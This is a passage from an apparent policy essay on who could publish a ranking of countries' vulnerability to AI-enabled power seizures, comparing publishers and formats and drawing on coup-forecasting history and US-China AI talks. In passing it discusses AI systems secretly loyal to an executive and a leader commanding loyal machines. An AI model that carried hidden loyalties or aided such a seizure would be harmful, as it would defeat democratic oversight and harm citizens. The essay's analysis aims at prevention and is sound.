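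A publisher that offended the AI companies could also lose access to their evidence. In September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditors' findings could be valuable to a ranking, but because the accord is voluntary, a publisher couldn't count on the companies to share them. Auditors looking for safety failures also might not check whether a system was secretly loyal to the chief executive who hired them.

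The United States is also negotiating with China about AI. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese text called the AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

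Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

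Human involvement helps prevent accidents but does little to prevent a power seizure, because a president who personally commands an army of loyal machines is still a human in control of them. A vulnerability ranking would have to assess which human is in control and who could stop him. Neither government has publicly put either issue on the agenda, and both could regard raising them as interference.

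A publisher with ties to the US government might also face pressure to delay publication. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. For most of the year, an official could have argued for holding back a bad score for either country until after the next summit.

China could more fairly object that the United States had restricted its access to AI and an American-funded publisher had then marked it down for the result. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November. If such rules leave fewer Chinese institutions with access to powerful AI, China could score worse on an indicator of how widely access is spread. Even if that score were accurate,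 the publisher would find it hard to look neutral.

### Publishers and formats

No publisher would be strong in every respect. The table below compares three types, judging mainly by the experience of other rankings.

| Publisher | Leverage | Independence | Access | Exposure to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental body | High, especially if it lends money | Low, because the ranked states govern it | Best, if members trust it with secrets | Members can cut its budget or block publication |
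| NGO | Depends on press attention | High only if its funding is varied | Poor for military and company secrets | Governments can ban it or cut grants |
| University consortium | Moderate, mostly through experts and the press | Fairly high if members are in several countries | Moderate, through interviews and surveys | Individual researchers and grants are exposed |

An intergovernmental body could learn the most but would have the hardest time publishing what it learned. The United States and China would probably both be members, and a bad score for either could come before a board that included both. An NGO could publish faster, but a defence ministry has little reason to talk to one.

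A university consortium seems the best choice to publish the public scores, provided that no country supplies most of its money and that members in other countries score any state where local researchers would be at risk. Its main weakness may be that it could stop producing scores. CoupCast moved from an NGO to one university and then to a researcher at another, and its estimates stopped. A consortium would need paid staff whose jobs didn't depend on one professor's interest.

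The format would also affect how much pressure the publisher faced.

| Format | Leverage | Independence | Access | Exposure to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ranks | Highest, because everyone understands them | Every place is worth lobbying for | Worst, since cooperation may bring embarrassment | Highest |
| Broad bands | Moderate | Pressure concentrates on countries near a boundary | Somewhat better | Lower, except for the worst band |
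| Confidential reports | Low unless the reader wants to act | Outsiders can't see if staff soften a finding | Best | Lowest, unless someone leaks a report |

Exact ranks would be hard to defend for a danger with no past cases, because nobody could show that the country in 14th place was more vulnerable than the one in 15th. Grouping countries into bands would imply less precision, but journalists could still rank them from the underlying scores, and withholding the scores would make the work harder to check. The publisher could instead give each score as a wide range, so that anyone who ranked the countries would have to ignore how much the ranges overlap.

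Confidential reports would suit command arrangements and other details that might help plotters, but they can go unused. Predictive Heuristics reported that in 2014 its forecasters ranked Thailand fourth of 168 countries for irregular regime change. The ranking was in a report for the Political Instability Task Force that they couldn't yet share. The army seized power that May. Ulfelder's public forecast, which had ranked Thailand tenth for coups that year, didn't prevent the coup either.

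### The case for publishing anyway

A confidential report on the danger of an AI-enabled power seizure might go to the person most likely to carry one out. If the main threat is a president, briefing his office tells him which safeguards an outsider has noticed. His ministers may depend on him for their jobs. Legislators, judges, opposition parties and voters have both a reason to act and some power to do it, but most of them would never see the report.

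Legislators are especially important because they can withhold money, demand audits and write limits on military AI into law. Forethought wants governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Legislators have many other things to worry about, but a published comparison would give them a simple question to ask a minister, such as why a neighbouring country lets an opposition committee inspect its military AI contracts when their own does not. That question is much harder for a minister to dismiss than a general warning about AI.

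Some of the costs would also look smaller from this point of view. An opposition party that uses a bad score against the government is doing its job, and the government may fix the problem to end the attacks. A president who wants to purge his officers can invent a plot without any ranking, but an independent published assessment gives the officers' defenders something to cite. Diplomatic quarrels are usually temporary, while Forethought warns that the leaders of a successful AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely, so preventing even one such coup would be worth many quarrels.

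Publishing early might also help. A leader who controls loyal AI systems may no longer have to care what voters think, so public pressure has to work before a leader gains that control. Forethought expects safeguards to be harder to remove if people have argued convincingly for them, which is difficult to do in secret.

The weak point in this case is that public warnings often change nothing. One Earth Future's director gave up CoupCast partly for this reason. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, by fp21, a group that wants foreign policy to make more use of evidence, quotes a researcher who compared ignored forecasts to the warnings of Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Publicity would also do least in countries without free elections or a working parliament, where people have few ways to act on a warning.

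Coup forecasts, however, gave readers very little to act on. A Thai voter who learned of the 11 percent risk couldn't undo the country's dozen past coups. The same voter could learn from a vulnerability ranking that parliament had no right to inspect the army's AI systems, and which bill would change that.
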